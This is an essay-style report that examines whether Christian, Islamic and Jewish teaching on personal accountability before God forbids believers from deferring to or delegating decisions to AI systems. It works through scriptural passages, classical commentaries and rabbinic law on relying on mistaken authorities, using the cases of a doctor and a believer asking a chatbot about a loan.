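# Personal accountability before God and whether it forbids deferring to AI

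## The question and the two readings

Christianity, Islam and Judaism teach that God will judge every person for their own conduct. Christians often describe this as giving an account to God, following Paul's letter to the Romans. Believers have always taken advice on how to act from priests, jurists, doctors and parents. They can now also take it from artificial intelligence (AI) systems and let those systems carry out decisions for them. The question is whether a person who must answer to God for a decision may leave it to an AI system.

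Religious people seem, if anything, readier than others to ask an AI for moral advice. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that more religious respondents were more open to seeking moral advice from AI chatbots. The link was explained mainly by a general habit of looking for moral guidance in many places, and to a lesser degree by a view of chatbots as moral authorities. Most respondents were Christian, and each study had only four Muslims and four Jews, so little can be concluded about Islam or Judaism. The main survey question was about how often people sought advice, not whether they followed it, and the religious dispute is mostly about following it.

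*When algorithms pretend to issue fatwas* (Alghifari, Artalim Zaim and colleagues, 2026) describes growing numbers of Muslims who consult AI on Islamic law, "effectively treating algorithms as muftis". A mufti is a scholar qualified to give a fatwa, a non-binding opinion on Islamic law.

### Two verses

Romans 14:12 is a favourite text of Christians who write about AI and responsibility. Paul writes there that "each one of us shall give account of himself to God", in the translation that heads *Our Accountability*, an older commentary on Bible Hub. A Christian learns from this that nobody is exempt and that nobody can give the account for someone else. According to the commentary, other people come into the account "only so far as they depend on us". Paul was trying to stop a quarrel among Roman Christians over food and holy days and was not proposing a theory of decision-making.

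The nearest counterpart in the Quran is 6:164, which Mustafa Khattab translates in part as "No soul burdened with sin will bear the burden of another." In Muhammad Asad's version, on the website Alim, the wrong a person commits rests "upon himself alone". The commentary *One's Burden of Sin Cannot Be Borne By Another* explains the verse as a reply to Meccans who had offered to carry the Muslims' sins, and concludes that guilt cannot pass even to someone willing to take it. Jews have a similar teaching in Ezekiel 18.

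Paul's verse is about who must give an account, while the Quranic verse is about who bears the guilt. Neither contains a rule about how a person must reach a decision, so readers who want such a rule have to infer it.

### Two readings

People who hold the **no-delegation reading** believe that anyone who will have to explain their conduct to God must make their own judgments. In their view, someone who acts on a machine's verdict has no reasons of their own to offer, and so has failed in their duty even if the verdict was right.

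A defender of the **answerable-deference reading** would reply that choosing whom to trust is an act like any other, and God will ask about it. A believer may therefore follow a judgment they did not make, as long as they remain answerable for relying on it, meaning that they can be asked to give their reasons. They may not excuse themselves by saying that somebody else made the decision.

Few writers on religion and AI hold either view in so pure a form. Rehman and Khalid (2026), in *Conscience after Code*, come close to the no-delegation reading. Drawing on *taqwa*, the Quranic idea of constant awareness of God, they argue that external rules cannot replace conscience and that AI must remain an assistant to people who judge by conscience. They also fear that people who hand "interpretive and evaluative labor to machines" will gradually lose the ability to judge seriously. An article by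 Joshua Arnold for The Washington Stand, a Christian news site, quotes a popular version of the idea, "You can't outsource your morality". Some people take the idea directly from Paul. In *The Line That Cannot Be Crossed*, the pseudonymous writer VCG @ LOR (2026) quotes Romans 14:12 and later warns against trusting tools "to replace conscience". That essay is weak evidence for what the verse means, but it shows that the verse is used this way.

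*Image and Artifact*, a confessional statement for evangelical Christians, is nearer to the answerable-deference reading. Theologia et Vita's *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026) introduced the statement in June. *Image and Artifact* holds that making and using AI is lawful, and it cites Romans 14:12 to hold makers and users answerable to God for their ends and for "the consequences they foresee or ought to foresee". A system's autonomy or opacity relieves nobody of this responsibility: "The plea that the machine did it will be no defense". A person could accept all of this, follow a machine's verdict, and then answer for having followed it. But the statement also denies that anyone may give a system "the trust, the finality, and the submission" that belong to God. A strict reader could take "finality" to rule out treating a machine's verdict as the last word on anything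 that matters.

Much religious writing on AI does not separate the two readings. Christianity Today (2019) reported on an evangelical statement whose signers deny that humans "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI. Someone who counts judging among those responsibilities will take this as the no-delegation reading. A defender of answerable deference can accept the same sentence, since on that view a person who defers does not cede accountability. Both sides accept that a machine is not a moral agent and cannot be blamed, but they disagree about what a person must do to stay responsible.

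### A doctor and a believer

Two examples will make the disagreement easier to see.

The first is a doctor who reads chest scans for signs of cancer. Her hospital has a diagnostic system that makes mistakes less often than she does. She believes she will answer to God for how she treats her patients, and she wonders whether she may simply accept the system's diagnoses.

Her religion gives her reasons to care about the AI's error rate. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, assess diagnostic systems by how they help preserve life, one of five basic aims that classical scholars found in Islamic law. They add that the Islamic tradition held medical practitioners liable for harm they could have foreseen. One of the two questions in *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*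 is how far AI alters the framework that Muslim jurists built for medical accountability.

The other example is a believer who asks a chatbot whether his religion permits a certain action, such as taking out a particular loan. In one real case, a Muslim asked the scholar Faraz Rabbani about this practice, saying they often consulted ChatGPT but doubted its answers and felt a lot of anxiety over religious questions. Rabbani's reply, *Can I Rely on ChatGPT for Islamic Guidance?*, allows the tool for "general orientation" but advises against relying on it for religious rulings or spiritual guidance.

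The cases differ in ways that matter later in this report. The doctor is an expert, the harm from a mistake falls on someone else, and a biopsy may eventually show whether she or the system was right. The believer is a layman asking about his own conduct, and no laboratory test will show whether the answer he reaches is right.

### Four degrees of reliance

"Relying on AI" can mean very different things. A person might only ask a system for information, or might weigh its advice against other considerations and then decide. They might also accept its verdict as given, or let it act with nobody reviewing what it does.

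| Degree of reliance | The doctor | The believer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | She has the system find the patient's earlier scans | He asks which verses and rulings deal with interest on loans |
| Weighing its advice | She reads the scan, compares her finding with the system's, and decides | He compares the chatbot's opinion with his teacher's, and decides |
| Adopting its verdict | She enters the system's diagnosis without working through the scan | He takes the loan because the chatbot's answer was that he may |
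| Letting it act unreviewed | The system clears scans and discharges patients, and she never sees the files | An AI agent runs his finances and takes any loan it classes as permissible, and he never sees the terms |

**Deference** means adopting another's verdict because it is theirs, without settling the matter for oneself. A doctor who works through the scan and happens to agree with the system has not deferred to it. **Delegation** means letting another make or carry out a decision, so that one no longer makes each decision oneself. The doctor who defers still handles every patient's file, but once she delegates, there are patients whose names she never learns.

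Asking AI for information or weighing its advice causes little trouble. The signers of the evangelical statement in Christianity Today approve of using AI "to inform and aid human reasoning and moral decision-making". The fatwa in About Islam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025) lets Muslims use AI to find and verify information, though not as a substitute for a reliable authority. Singapore's Islamic Religious Council has gone further and adapted a language model to make fatwa research faster and more accurate, according to the Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth's *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026). Qualified religious teachers keep oversight of the final rulings. As described, this is weighing advice, but it would become deference if the teachers came to sign whatever the model produced, and an outsider might have trouble telling which was happening.

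The dispute concerns the last two rows of the table. Despite its name, the no-delegation reading rules out both, because the person did not make the judgment in either case. The answerable-deference reading can allow both. Unreviewed action is harder to justify on this reading, because the person must answer for particular decisions they never knew about, and their only defence is their reason for trusting the system in general.

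Some guidance does not fit neatly under either reading. AbuTaleb and colleagues suggest that AI should serve as "transparent intellectual scaffolding" and should not replace human moral reasoning. They also suggest that AI systems refer personal religious questions to a qualified human scholar. The believer with the loan would then defer to a person, so on this view the problem with deferring to the chatbot cannot be deference alone.

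### What a person might answer for

Suppose the doctor adopts the system's verdict that a scan is clear and sends the patient home, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. God might ask her about several things:

- the act, which was sending the patient home;
- the judgment behind the act, namely that the scan showed no cancer;
- the choice to rely on the system, for this kind of scan and with what she knew of its record;
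- the outcome, a cancer that went untreated.

She cannot pass any of these to the machine. Compelling Truth's *Can AI possess moral responsibility or who holds accountability?*, a Christian question-and-answer page, gives the common view: humans are personally accountable to God, and AI is "neither responsible nor accountable for its decisions and actions". Religious writers differ more over what a person is accountable for. The commentary on Bible Hub includes a person's actions, thoughts, words and intentions, and above all the person's own self, "of what he was as well as of what he did". That plainly covers the act, and it seems to cover the judgment too, since a judgment is a thought. *Image and Artifact* adds outcomes, but only those a person foresaw or should have foreseen. It also places responsibility for what a machine does on the people who "design, deploy, and direct it", which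 comes close to naming the choice to rely on the machine.

Both readings hold the doctor accountable for the act, but they differ over the judgment behind it. If she must account for the judgment as her own, she must have made it herself, and the system's verdict cannot substitute for hers. On the answerable-deference reading, she can account for the judgment by defending her choice to rely on the system. Asked why she thought the scan was clear, she may reply that the system found it clear and that she had good grounds for trusting it on scans of this kind. The central philosophical issue between the readings is whether this reply answers the question or avoids it.

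The outcome is weak evidence for either reading. If the scan had really been clear, nobody would have been harmed, but a defender of the no-delegation reading would still say that she had failed to judge for herself.

### Why better performance sharpens the question

If a chatbot often gets Islamic law wrong, that is reason enough for a believer not to follow it, whatever he thinks about accountability. Both readings therefore lead to the same conclusion in this case.

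Many existing refusals are at least partly of this kind. Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, has forbidden Muslims to rely entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, citing the risk of conjecture and inaccuracy, according to Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). Rabbani combines two kinds of reason. The first is that ChatGPT "may simply be wrong" and cannot weigh the questioner's circumstances. The second is that sacred knowledge comes from trustworthy, qualified people. Both support the same advice while the tool is unreliable, but only the second would still apply to a much more reliable tool.

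**Superior performance** means that an AI system makes fewer or less serious errors than the person who would otherwise decide, on a stated task and measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the doctor misjudges eighty scans in every thousand and the system fifty. If she keeps her own reading whenever they disagree, thirty more patients per thousand get a wrong diagnosis than if she always adopts the system's. The measure matters because the system could err less often and still be the worse choice, for example if her errors were mostly false alarms and its errors were mostly missed tumours.

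The objections that aren't about accuracy would still apply if AI performed better. The Washington Stand says the difference between AI and the guidance of the Holy Spirit is "not a matter of capability or scale but of kind". The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical site, warns readers against treating AI as a pastor, partly because it will not "give an account for your life on the last day", as the New Testament expects church leaders to do for the people in their care. The fatwa on About Islam rests partly on *isnad*, the chain of named teachers through whom Muslims trace religious knowledge back to its source.

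Susienka makes a secular objection of the same type in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. A person who faces life in prison, or who loses coverage for a life-saving treatment, deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what is at stake for them. The doctor's patients might want that from her even if the system reads scans better than she does.

It is also hard to say what superior performance would mean in the believer's case. Follow-up tests can show which medical diagnoses were wrong. For religious rulings, one could count how often the chatbot's answers match those of qualified muftis, but muftis disagree with one another, and matching the majority is not the same as being right before God.

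## What the verses say in their settings

A believer might find either of two prohibitions in these verses. One is on moving guilt to somebody else, as people do when they say that a sin belongs to whoever advised it. The other is on relying on somebody else's judgment at all. Defenders of answerable deference already accept the first, so only the second would settle the dispute against them. Read in their settings, the passages divide like this:

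| Passage | Does it bar moving guilt to another? | Does it bar relying on another's judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Romans 14:12 | Yes, by implication | No |
| Romans 14:5 and 14:23 | Not their subject | Yes, while one is unconvinced; how far beyond food and holy days is disputed |
| Galatians 6:2-5 | Yes | No |
| Hebrews 13:17 | Not their subject | No, it commands obedience to church leaders |
| Quran 6:164 and 29:12-13 | Yes | No, apart from following others into disbelief |
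| Quran 16:25 | Yes, though misleaders acquire guilt of their own | No, but having been misled is no excuse |
| Quran 17:36 | Not its subject | Disputed |
| Quran 33:67-68 | Yes | Only where the leaders lead away from God |
| Ezekiel 18 | Yes, between generations | No |

### The argument of Romans 14

Paul writes about Christians who eat anything and Christians who eat only vegetables, and about those who keep holy days and those who don't. He calls the scrupulous ones "weak" in faith. The weak must not judge the strong, and the strong must not despise the weak, because a servant answers only to his own master (14:3-4). Both groups are trying to honour the same Lord (14:6-9). All of them will stand before God's judgment seat, and Paul quotes Isaiah that every knee will bow (14:10-11). He concludes that each will give an account to God (14:12) and therefore urges, "Let us not therefore judge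 one another any more" (14:13).

Verse 12 is therefore a reason for leaving other people alone. William Sanday and Arthur Headlam, whose commentary appears as Bible Hub's *Romans 14*, stress the contrast between answering to God and answering to man. According to the older commentary on Bible Hub, Paul came to the statement "quite incidentally". Using verse 12 to tell another Christian how she must reach her decisions is close to doing what Paul wrote it to prevent.

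Scholars disagree about whether there was a real quarrel in Rome. Sanday and Headlam think Paul was writing generally and chose the vegetarian as an extreme example of a scrupulous person. McCruden (2005), in *Judgment and Life for the Lord*, argues that worries about food were probably real, but that Paul kept his language unspecific to teach the unity of Jews and Gentiles. McCruden also considers whether Paul was thinking of his own reputation, since some Romans may have distrusted him for his views on the Jewish law. The more general Paul's purpose was, the easier it is to apply his principles to new matters. But on all these accounts he was writing about how Christians should treat one another.

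### "Give an account"

The Greek expression is *logon didonai*, to give a *logos*, a word that can mean a statement, a reason or a financial reckoning. Newman and Nida (1973), in *Translation commentary on Romans 14:12*, suggest that Bible translators render it either as having to explain to God "what one has done and why one has done it" or simply as having to answer for what one did.

The first rendering gives the no-delegation reading some support, because a person who copied a verdict may seem to have no "why". But "I trusted her because she had been right before" is also a why, and the Greek does not specify which reasons God will accept. In Luke 16:2 a rich man demands the same kind of account from his steward. The steward is accused of wasting his master's goods, and nobody in the parable asks whether he made each decision himself.

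Several manuscripts, including the important Codex Vaticanus, lack the words "to God" at the end of Romans 14:12. Their absence barely changes the meaning, since Paul says two verses earlier that everyone will stand before God.

### Being convinced in one's own mind

Two other verses in the chapter give the no-delegation reading more support. Paul writes of holy days, "Let every man be fully persuaded in his own mind" (14:5). Sanday and Headlam take him to mean that a Christian must do what the *nous*, the highest intellectual faculty, finds to be right. In 14:23 Paul adds that a person who eats while doubting stands condemned, "for whatsoever is not of faith is sin". Sanday and Headlam take faith here to mean a strong conviction of what is right, and the sinner to be someone who weakly goes along with other people's customs.

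Paul's handling of his own opinion also suggests that better judgment is not always a sufficient reason to defer. He agrees with the strong and is "persuaded by the Lord Jesus" that no food is unclean in itself (14:14). The weak therefore have better judges available, including an apostle, yet Paul never tells them to eat on his authority, though this was an ideal occasion to do so. He tells the strong to give up meat if eating it would push a weaker Christian into acting against conscience.

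This is a much better argument for the no-delegation reading than anything in verse 12, but it still falls short of a general rule. Paul regards food and holy days as matters on which God accepts either choice, so a Christian who abstains from meat needlessly loses little. If a doctor misses a tumour because she insisted on her own judgment, the harm is much greater and falls on her patient.

Interpreters have long disagreed about how far verse 23 extends. Sanday and Headlam warn against applying it to "cases different in character from those St. Paul is considering". John Chrysostom likewise held that Paul was speaking of the matter in hand and "not of everything". Augustine, however, applied the verse to unbelievers and concluded that even their good works were sins. Thomas Aquinas took it to mean that anything done against conscience is sin.

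Aquinas's version would cover a doctor reading scans, but it would not stop her from deferring to a diagnostic system. If she is fully persuaded that the system is more reliable than she is, she can follow it with a clear conscience. She would go against her conscience if she remained convinced that she saw a tumour but entered "clear" because her hospital expected her to agree with the system. Likewise, a Christian who asks a chatbot about a loan and still has doubts after reading the answer should not take the loan. In Paul's argument, acting despite the doubt would condemn him, and the chatbot's answer doesn't remove the doubt unless it convinces him.

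A person can also be convinced that they ought to follow an authority. Sanday and Headlam think a mature Christian should treat church rules about fasts and feast days this way. He knows that these observances are indifferent in themselves, but he chooses to keep the rules out of respect for the church that made them. Sanday and Headlam see no conflict between this and being persuaded in one's own mind.

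### Burdens and leaders

In Galatians 6 Paul writes "Bear ye one another's burdens" in verse 2 and "every man shall bear his own burden" in verse 5, which seem to contradict each other. The Greek word for "burdens" in verse 2 is *barē*, and the word for "burden" in verse 5 is *phortion*. Many commentators explain the first as a crushing weight that neighbours should help to lift and the second as the pack that each traveller carries. Others doubt that the words differ so clearly, since Matthew 23:4 combines the two roots in a single phrase for heavy loads, and they rely on the context instead.

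Galatians 6:5 is part of a warning against pride. Paul says Christians should gently restore a person caught in wrongdoing (6:1), and each should test his own work without measuring himself against somebody else (6:4). A person's own load is therefore responsibility for his own work, and comparing himself with a worse neighbour does not reduce it. Testing one's own work does require some independent judgment. But in 6:6 Paul tells students to share good things with their teachers, so he can hardly have meant verse 5 as a ban on learning from others. He does not say whether students should accept what they cannot check.

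Hebrews 13:17 is harder to reconcile with the no-delegation reading. The anonymous author tells a Christian community to "obey them that have the rule over you, and submit yourselves", because these leaders keep watch over souls "as they that must give account". The phrase "give account" translates the same Greek idiom as in Romans 14:12. The early Christians who used it evidently saw no contradiction between giving a final account and obeying another person.

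The leaders' account also does not replace the followers' own. Bible Gateway's *Asbury Bible Commentary* explains that in Romans 14:12 each person gives an account "of himself, not others". That fits Hebrews if the leaders answer for their own work, which is how well they kept watch, and the members of the community still answer for themselves.

Interpreters disagree about how much obedience the author wanted. The first verb, *peithesthe*, can mean "be persuaded by" as well as "obey". The second, *hypeikete*, means "yield", so even a softer translation keeps some deference. The author also gives grounds for that deference in 13:7, where he asks his readers to consider how their leaders' lives turned out and to imitate their faith, which amounts to trusting people on their record.

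Hebrews 13:17 is a very strong precedent for answerable deference to a human adviser, and it defeats the claim that accountability rules out all deference. But it does not license deference to AI. The record in Hebrews is one of faithful living, and the stated reason for obedience is that the leaders will themselves answer to God. A diagnostic system can have an excellent record on scans, but it will not answer to God for its advice.

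### The offer to carry other people's sins

*Tafsir al-Baghawi*, a classical Sunni commentary, describes the Meccan offer behind Quran 6:164. It cites a report from Ibn Abbas, Muhammad's cousin, that an opponent, al-Walid ibn al-Mughira, used to tell people he would carry their burdens if they followed his way.

In 29:12 the disbelievers make the believers nearly the same proposal, asking them to follow the disbelievers' way and promising to bear their sins. Ibn Kathir's *Tafsir*, a fourteenth-century commentary, compares this to a person saying, "Do this, and your sin will be on my shoulders." God calls the speakers liars because they cannot do what they promise. Ibn Kathir also rejects the invitation to follow them, because their way was disbelief. He does not object here to following as such.

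Muhammad Shafi, in the twentieth-century *Tafsir Maarif ul Quran*, distinguishes two forms of the bargain: the sin could pass to the other person's record, or it could stay on the sinner's record while the other person took the punishment. He concludes that both are ruled out. Commenting on 29:12, Shafi recalls a story behind another sura in which some disbelievers persuaded a naive friend to pay them to suffer his torment for him in the hereafter. The friend paid part of the money and then stopped.

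The principle also protects people. According to Shafi, Muhammad's wife Aisha quoted 6:164 against a report that the dead suffer when the living weep for them. She said the man who passed on the report never lied but might have misheard. She used her own judgment to weigh a trustworthy person's word against what she considered stronger evidence, but she did not suggest that a believer should never take anybody's word.

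In *Sura 29 Aya 12*, Yusuf Ali uses the verse to reject "vicarious atonement", the belief that one person can make amends for another's sins. Most Christians believe that Christ bore human sins, so they can accept the principle only with an exception for him. Because that exception is only for Christ, it does not affect whether people may defer to AI.

### Those who mislead and those who obey them

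At first, 16:25 seems to contradict all of this. In Mustafa Khattab's translation, people who mislead others will carry their own burdens in full, along with "some of the burdens of those they mislead without knowledge". If part of a follower's burden passes to the leader, the follower might expect to carry less.

Commentators disagree about what burden the leader carries. A gloss on Hadith Unlocked's *quran:16:25* keeps the word "some". Al-Qurtubi, a thirteenth-century jurist, argues in *Tafseer al-Qurtubi* that the Arabic preposition *min* does not mean "some of" here, and that misleaders bear a burden equal to that of all their followers. Shafi says the extra burden is the misleader's own sin of misleading. Shia commentators summarised in WikiShia's *Verse 164 of Sura al-An'am* similarly hold that no sin passes to an unconnected person, but that whoever causes an act becomes a partner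 in its results.

None of these explanations reduces the follower's guilt. Ibn Kathir writes that the misleaders' extra burden will not reduce that of the misled "in the slightest", and al-Qurtubi takes the same view from Mujahid, an early authority. By this reasoning, a company that knowingly built a misleading chatbot could acquire guilt for its users' sins, but the users would still bear all of their own.

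It is less clear whether an innocent mistake counts as a sin. Al-Qurtubi applies the words "without knowledge" to the misleaders, who did not realise what sins they were taking on. Grammatically, the words could also describe the followers, who did not know that the people they followed were wrong. On that reading, ignorance doesn't excuse the followers either. But these followers had joined the misleaders in dismissing God's revelation as ancient fables, so they are a poor comparison for a believer who trusted a chatbot in good faith and got a wrong answer about a loan.

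The closest match to "the machine told me to" is in 33:67-68, where people in hell plead that they obeyed leaders who led them astray, and ask God to double those leaders' punishment. The plea does not get them out of hell, and when others make a similar request in 7:38, God answers that everyone's punishment is doubled.

In the verse just before the plea, these people wish they had obeyed God and the Messenger. They regret whom they obeyed and do not wish they had worked everything out for themselves. A no-delegation reader can fairly point out that they are suffering for something they did in obedience. The passage does rule out obedience as an excuse, and it condemns people who follow leaders away from God. But a wish for better obedience is an odd basis for a ban on all deference.

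Some commentators criticise imitation more directly. In 21:54 Abraham tells idol-worshippers that they and their forefathers are in error. Al-Zamakhshari comments in *al-Kashshaf* that the imitators and the people they imitate are lost together, because neither has proof. His criticism would not obviously apply to someone whose guide did have proof.

### Following what one does not know

Of the Quranic verses, 17:36 is the most promising for the no-delegation reading. In Khattab's translation it begins "Do not follow what you have no ˹sure˺ knowledge of", then warns that God will call people to account for their hearing, sight and intellect. The verse puts accountability together with the use of one's own faculties, which 6:164 does not.

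The earliest explanations of the verse are narrower than its wording. Ibn Kathir collects several, which concern speech. Ibn Abbas took the verse to forbid saying what one does not know, Muhammad ibn al-Hanafiyya took it to forbid false witness, and Qatada, another early authority, took it to forbid claiming to have seen, heard or known something when one has not. Most deference to AI would not break these rules. But a doctor would break Qatada's rule if she signed a statement that she had examined a scan when she had only copied the system's diagnosis, even if the diagnosis was right.

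Modern commentators often go further. In eQuranLibrary's *Tafheem-ul-Quran*, the twentieth-century commentator Maududi extends the verse to every part of life, including law, politics and science, and reads it as forbidding people to follow guesswork in any of them. On this view, nobody may follow an AI system without grounds for trusting it. Whether a person with good grounds is still guessing depends on what counts as knowledge, which the commentators disagree about.

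WikiShia's *Qur'an 17:36* sets out three positions:

- Tabataba'i, a Shia philosopher and commentator, counts any awareness that matches reality as knowledge, including what a person gets by following someone else. He considers it natural to consult experts on matters one cannot verify.
- Fakhr al-Razi, a medieval Sunni theologian, extends the prohibition to conjecture, but makes an exception for religious rulings where the community agrees that conjecture is enough. Tabataba'i replies that no exception is needed. If there is a sound reason for acting on a conjecture, then acting on it amounts to following knowledge.
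- Mughniyya, another Shia commentator, reports an inference that someone able to derive religious rulings from the sources may not imitate anyone else, since he would be abandoning his own knowledge to follow another's.

Tabataba'i's position is very close to answerable deference. The inference in Mughniyya is a no-delegation rule, but only for experts. If this rule were extended from religious law to medicine, the layman in the running examples could rely on a competent authority about his loan, but the doctor, who can read scans, would have to read them herself. That extension isn't obviously legitimate, because Mughniyya's expert gives up knowledge by deferring, whereas a doctor whose system is right more often than she is may gain some.

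Sunni scholars have disagreed over the same verse when debating *taqlid*, which one medieval jurist defined as accepting another's opinion without knowing where he got it. In *Refutation of Personal Taqleed from Qur'an, Sunnah & Ijmāʿ*, Ali Zaee lists al-Ghazali, al-Suyuti and Ibn al-Qayyim among those who cited 17:36 against the practice. Ali Zaee is a polemicist, and his list is better evidence that scholars used the verse this way than of how far each of them would have extended the argument.

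The Indian scholar al-Kiranawi (2011), in *Al-Din al-Qayyim*, a translation of a treatise from the 1930s, defends *taqlid* against Ibn al-Qayyim. He relies on another Quranic verse, "Ask the people of remembrance if you do not know" (16:43). He also accuses his opponents of inconsistency. They refuse to follow the great jurists and insist on checking rulings against authentic reports of Muhammad's words, but they trust earlier specialists' judgment that the reports are authentic. This is a good point against banning all deference, but it doesn't show that a chatbot belongs among the people of remembrance.

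### Ezekiel 18

The fullest statement of individual guilt in the Hebrew Bible comes from Ezekiel, a prophet among the Judeans exiled to Babylon in the sixth century BCE. The exiles blamed their misfortune on their ancestors and quoted a proverb in which parents eat sour grapes and their children's teeth are set on edge. *Responsibility for Sin in Ezekiel 18:21-28* (Rudzinski, 2019) explains the proverb as expressing the older belief that a community shares its members' guilt. People began to question that belief seriously around the time Jerusalem fell.

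Ezekiel answers with the example of a righteous man, his wicked son and his righteous grandson. God judges each by what he did himself: "The son shall not bear the iniquity of the father" (18:20), and a father's goodness will not save a wicked son either. Ezekiel then applies the idea within a single life. A wicked man who turns from his sins will live, and a righteous man who takes up wickedness will die.

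Many readers find a universal doctrine of individual responsibility in Ezekiel 18. The biblical scholar Walter Brueggemann, in a passage discussed in First Things' *Ezekiel 18*, objects that this reading detaches the chapter from its setting, where Ezekiel had a pastoral message for one generation. Bible Gateway's *Ezekiel 18* agrees that God holds each person accountable but finds that the prophet's focus is still communal. According to Mol's *Collective and Individual Responsibility* (2009), Henry Wheeler Robinson's theory of "corporate personality" seemed to settle the debate in the early twentieth century, until scholars rejected the theory's foundations.

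They also disagree about how new Ezekiel's teaching was. Working Preacher's *Commentary on Ezekiel 18:1-4, 25-32* (2023) notes that the chapter seems to present individual responsibility as new. Yet Deuteronomy 24:16 also forbids putting children to death for their fathers' crimes. By contrast, in Joshua 7 Achan's whole family suffers for his sin, which SermonIndex discusses as a classic case of corporate responsibility.

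Even when interpreted as applying to everyone, Ezekiel 18 is about whose sin God punishes. It comes closest to addressing reliance on others' judgment in verse 14, where the grandson sees his father's sins, considers them, and does not do the same. He had to judge that his father was a bad example, but he is righteous because he keeps God's laws, and Ezekiel does not require him to work those laws out for himself.

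Two other passages in Ezekiel deal with bad advisers. In 3:18 God tells the prophet that if he fails to warn a wicked man, the man will die for his own sin, and God will also hold Ezekiel responsible for the man's death. As in Quran 16:25, the adviser's guilt does not reduce the other person's. In 14:10 a prophet who gives a false answer and the person who consulted him receive the same punishment. But that person had come with idols in his heart, so consulting a prophet was only part of his offence.

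## Who answers when religious advice is wrong

In Ezekiel 14, the false prophet and the person who consults him receive the same punishment. Elsewhere in scripture and religious law, blame is often divided unequally, and the follower's share usually depends on how much he already knew.

### The man of God and the old prophet

In 1 Kings 13 a man of God from Judah goes to Bethel to denounce the altar where King Jeroboam is about to burn incense. God has ordered him not to eat or drink there and not to go home by the way he came. He obeys when the king offers him a meal. Then an old prophet from Bethel rides after him and claims that an angel, speaking for God, wants the man to come back and eat. "But he lied unto him," the narrator adds (13:18). The man of God believes him and goes back. While the two are at the table, God's word really does come to the old prophet, who has to condemn his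 guest for disobedience. A lion kills the man on his way home.

The narrator mentions no punishment for the old prophet who lied. The prophet mourns his victim, the man of God, as a brother, buries him in his own grave and asks his sons to bury him there too when he dies. Centuries later King Josiah leaves the grave alone for the man of God's sake, which also protects the old prophet's bones (2 Kings 23:17-18).

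The story fits a no-delegation reading well, because the man of God died even though he had decent grounds for trusting his adviser, a fellow prophet to whom God did sometimes speak. But he also had a direct order from God, which he had just repeated to the old prophet. The rabbis of the Talmud, the main collection of ancient Jewish legal debate, cite him as an example of a prophet who broke his own prophecy (Sanhedrin 89b). On their view, his offence was disobeying a command he had received himself.

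The man of God is a poor match for most people who seek advice, because he already knew what God had forbidden. The believer in the running example asks a chatbot about a loan because he doesn't know whether God forbids it. He would be in the man of God's position if he knew the loan was forbidden and took it because the chatbot claimed to have found an exception.

### Relying on a mistaken court

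The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around 200 CE, has a tractate on mistaken rulings. Suppose a court permits something that the Torah forbids, such as eating a certain kind of animal fat, and a man eats it relying on the ruling. Someone who sinned unwittingly normally had to bring a sin-offering to the Temple. According to Sefaria's *Mishnah Horayot*, an online translation, this man is exempt because "he associated his action with the ruling of the court" (1:1). But a judge, or a student qualified to rule, must bring the offering if he acts on the ruling knowing that the majority was wrong.

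A scholar who knew that the act was forbidden seems to have sinned deliberately, yet this offering is only for unwitting sins. In Hadran's *Horayot 2*, a translation on a Talmud study site, the rabbis explain that he believed he had a duty to obey the Sages even when he was certain they were mistaken. He was wrong about when to defer, which is nearly the same mistake the man of God made, and that error doesn't exempt him.

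The scholar is liable because of what he knew, and being able to work out the answer would not by itself make him liable. A doctor who sees a tumour on a scan but enters "clear" because the diagnostic system did closely resembles him. A doctor who adopts the system's verdict without looking does not, although she may be negligent for other reasons. One difference favours the doctor in both cases. The scholar in the Talmud is right and the court is wrong, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a good system only thinks she is right. The rule was not made for people in her position, and it does not help her decide how sure she must be before overruling the system.

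The same rule exempts only people who defer to the court. The rabbis extended liability to a person who treats legal rulings with contempt and relies on his own understanding. If he happens to do what the court has wrongly permitted, he must bring the offering, because he was not relying on the court.

The exemption for relying on a mistaken ruling has strict limits. In Horayot 1:2, the judges discover their error and reverse the ruling, but a man who has not heard about the reversal acts on the old ruling. Rabbi Shimon exempts him. Another rabbi requires a provisional offering if the man was at home and nothing if he had gone overseas. Rabbi Akiva explains that the man at home could have heard of the reversal, while the traveller could not. A believer who relies on a chatbot's answer from last year, when a minute's search would turn up a corrected one, is in the same position as the man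 at home.

Some rulings are also too flawed to rely on. If the judges declare that the Torah contains no Sabbath, they have shown ignorance and have not issued a legal ruling (1:3). Later Jewish law requires everyone who followed them to bring their own offering. A ruling also does not fully count if one of the judges was unfit to sit or told his colleagues that they were mistaken (1:4). As in 1 Kings 13, being deceived does not protect people. If the judges knew that their ruling was false, each person who followed it in good faith must still bring an offering.

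Many rabbis did not accept the exemption even for an honest mistake. In Hadran's translation, the early authority Shmuel attributes the exemption to Rabbi Yehuda and reports that the other Sages held the individual liable. The Sages also limited the special offering for a communal error to rulings of the High Court, which excluded mistakes by lesser courts and would also exclude those of an AI system.

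Even so, the stricter opinion gives the no-delegation reading little support. The Sages who made the follower bring an offering thought he needed atonement for a forbidden act he had done innocently, but they did not tell him to stop following the court. A person can owe something for the result of relying on an authority even if it was not wrong to rely on it.

### No agent for a transgression

In Jewish law a person can usually appoint an agent, whose acts count as that person's own. A man can become engaged this way. But he cannot appoint an agent to sin for him. If he tells a competent adult to steal an ox and the adult does so, the adult is the thief. Hadran's *Kiddushin 42* gives the reason as a question: when the words of the Master (God) conflict with those of the student (a human being), whose words should a person heed?

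Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* discusses a medieval explanation that the sender can plead he never expected the agent to obey him, since the agent ought to have listened to God.

The sender still bears some responsibility. Nevins (2019), a rabbi who wrote a legal opinion on AI and autonomous machines, cites the twelfth-century jurist Maimonides for the view that a person who encourages another's wrongdoing is a partner in the sin. An early dissenter, Shammai the Elder, held the sender liable because the Bible blames King David for the death of Uriah, which David arranged through his general Joab. One suggestion in the Talmud, in Sefaria's translation, is that Shammai meant liability under the laws of Heaven, which no human court enforces.

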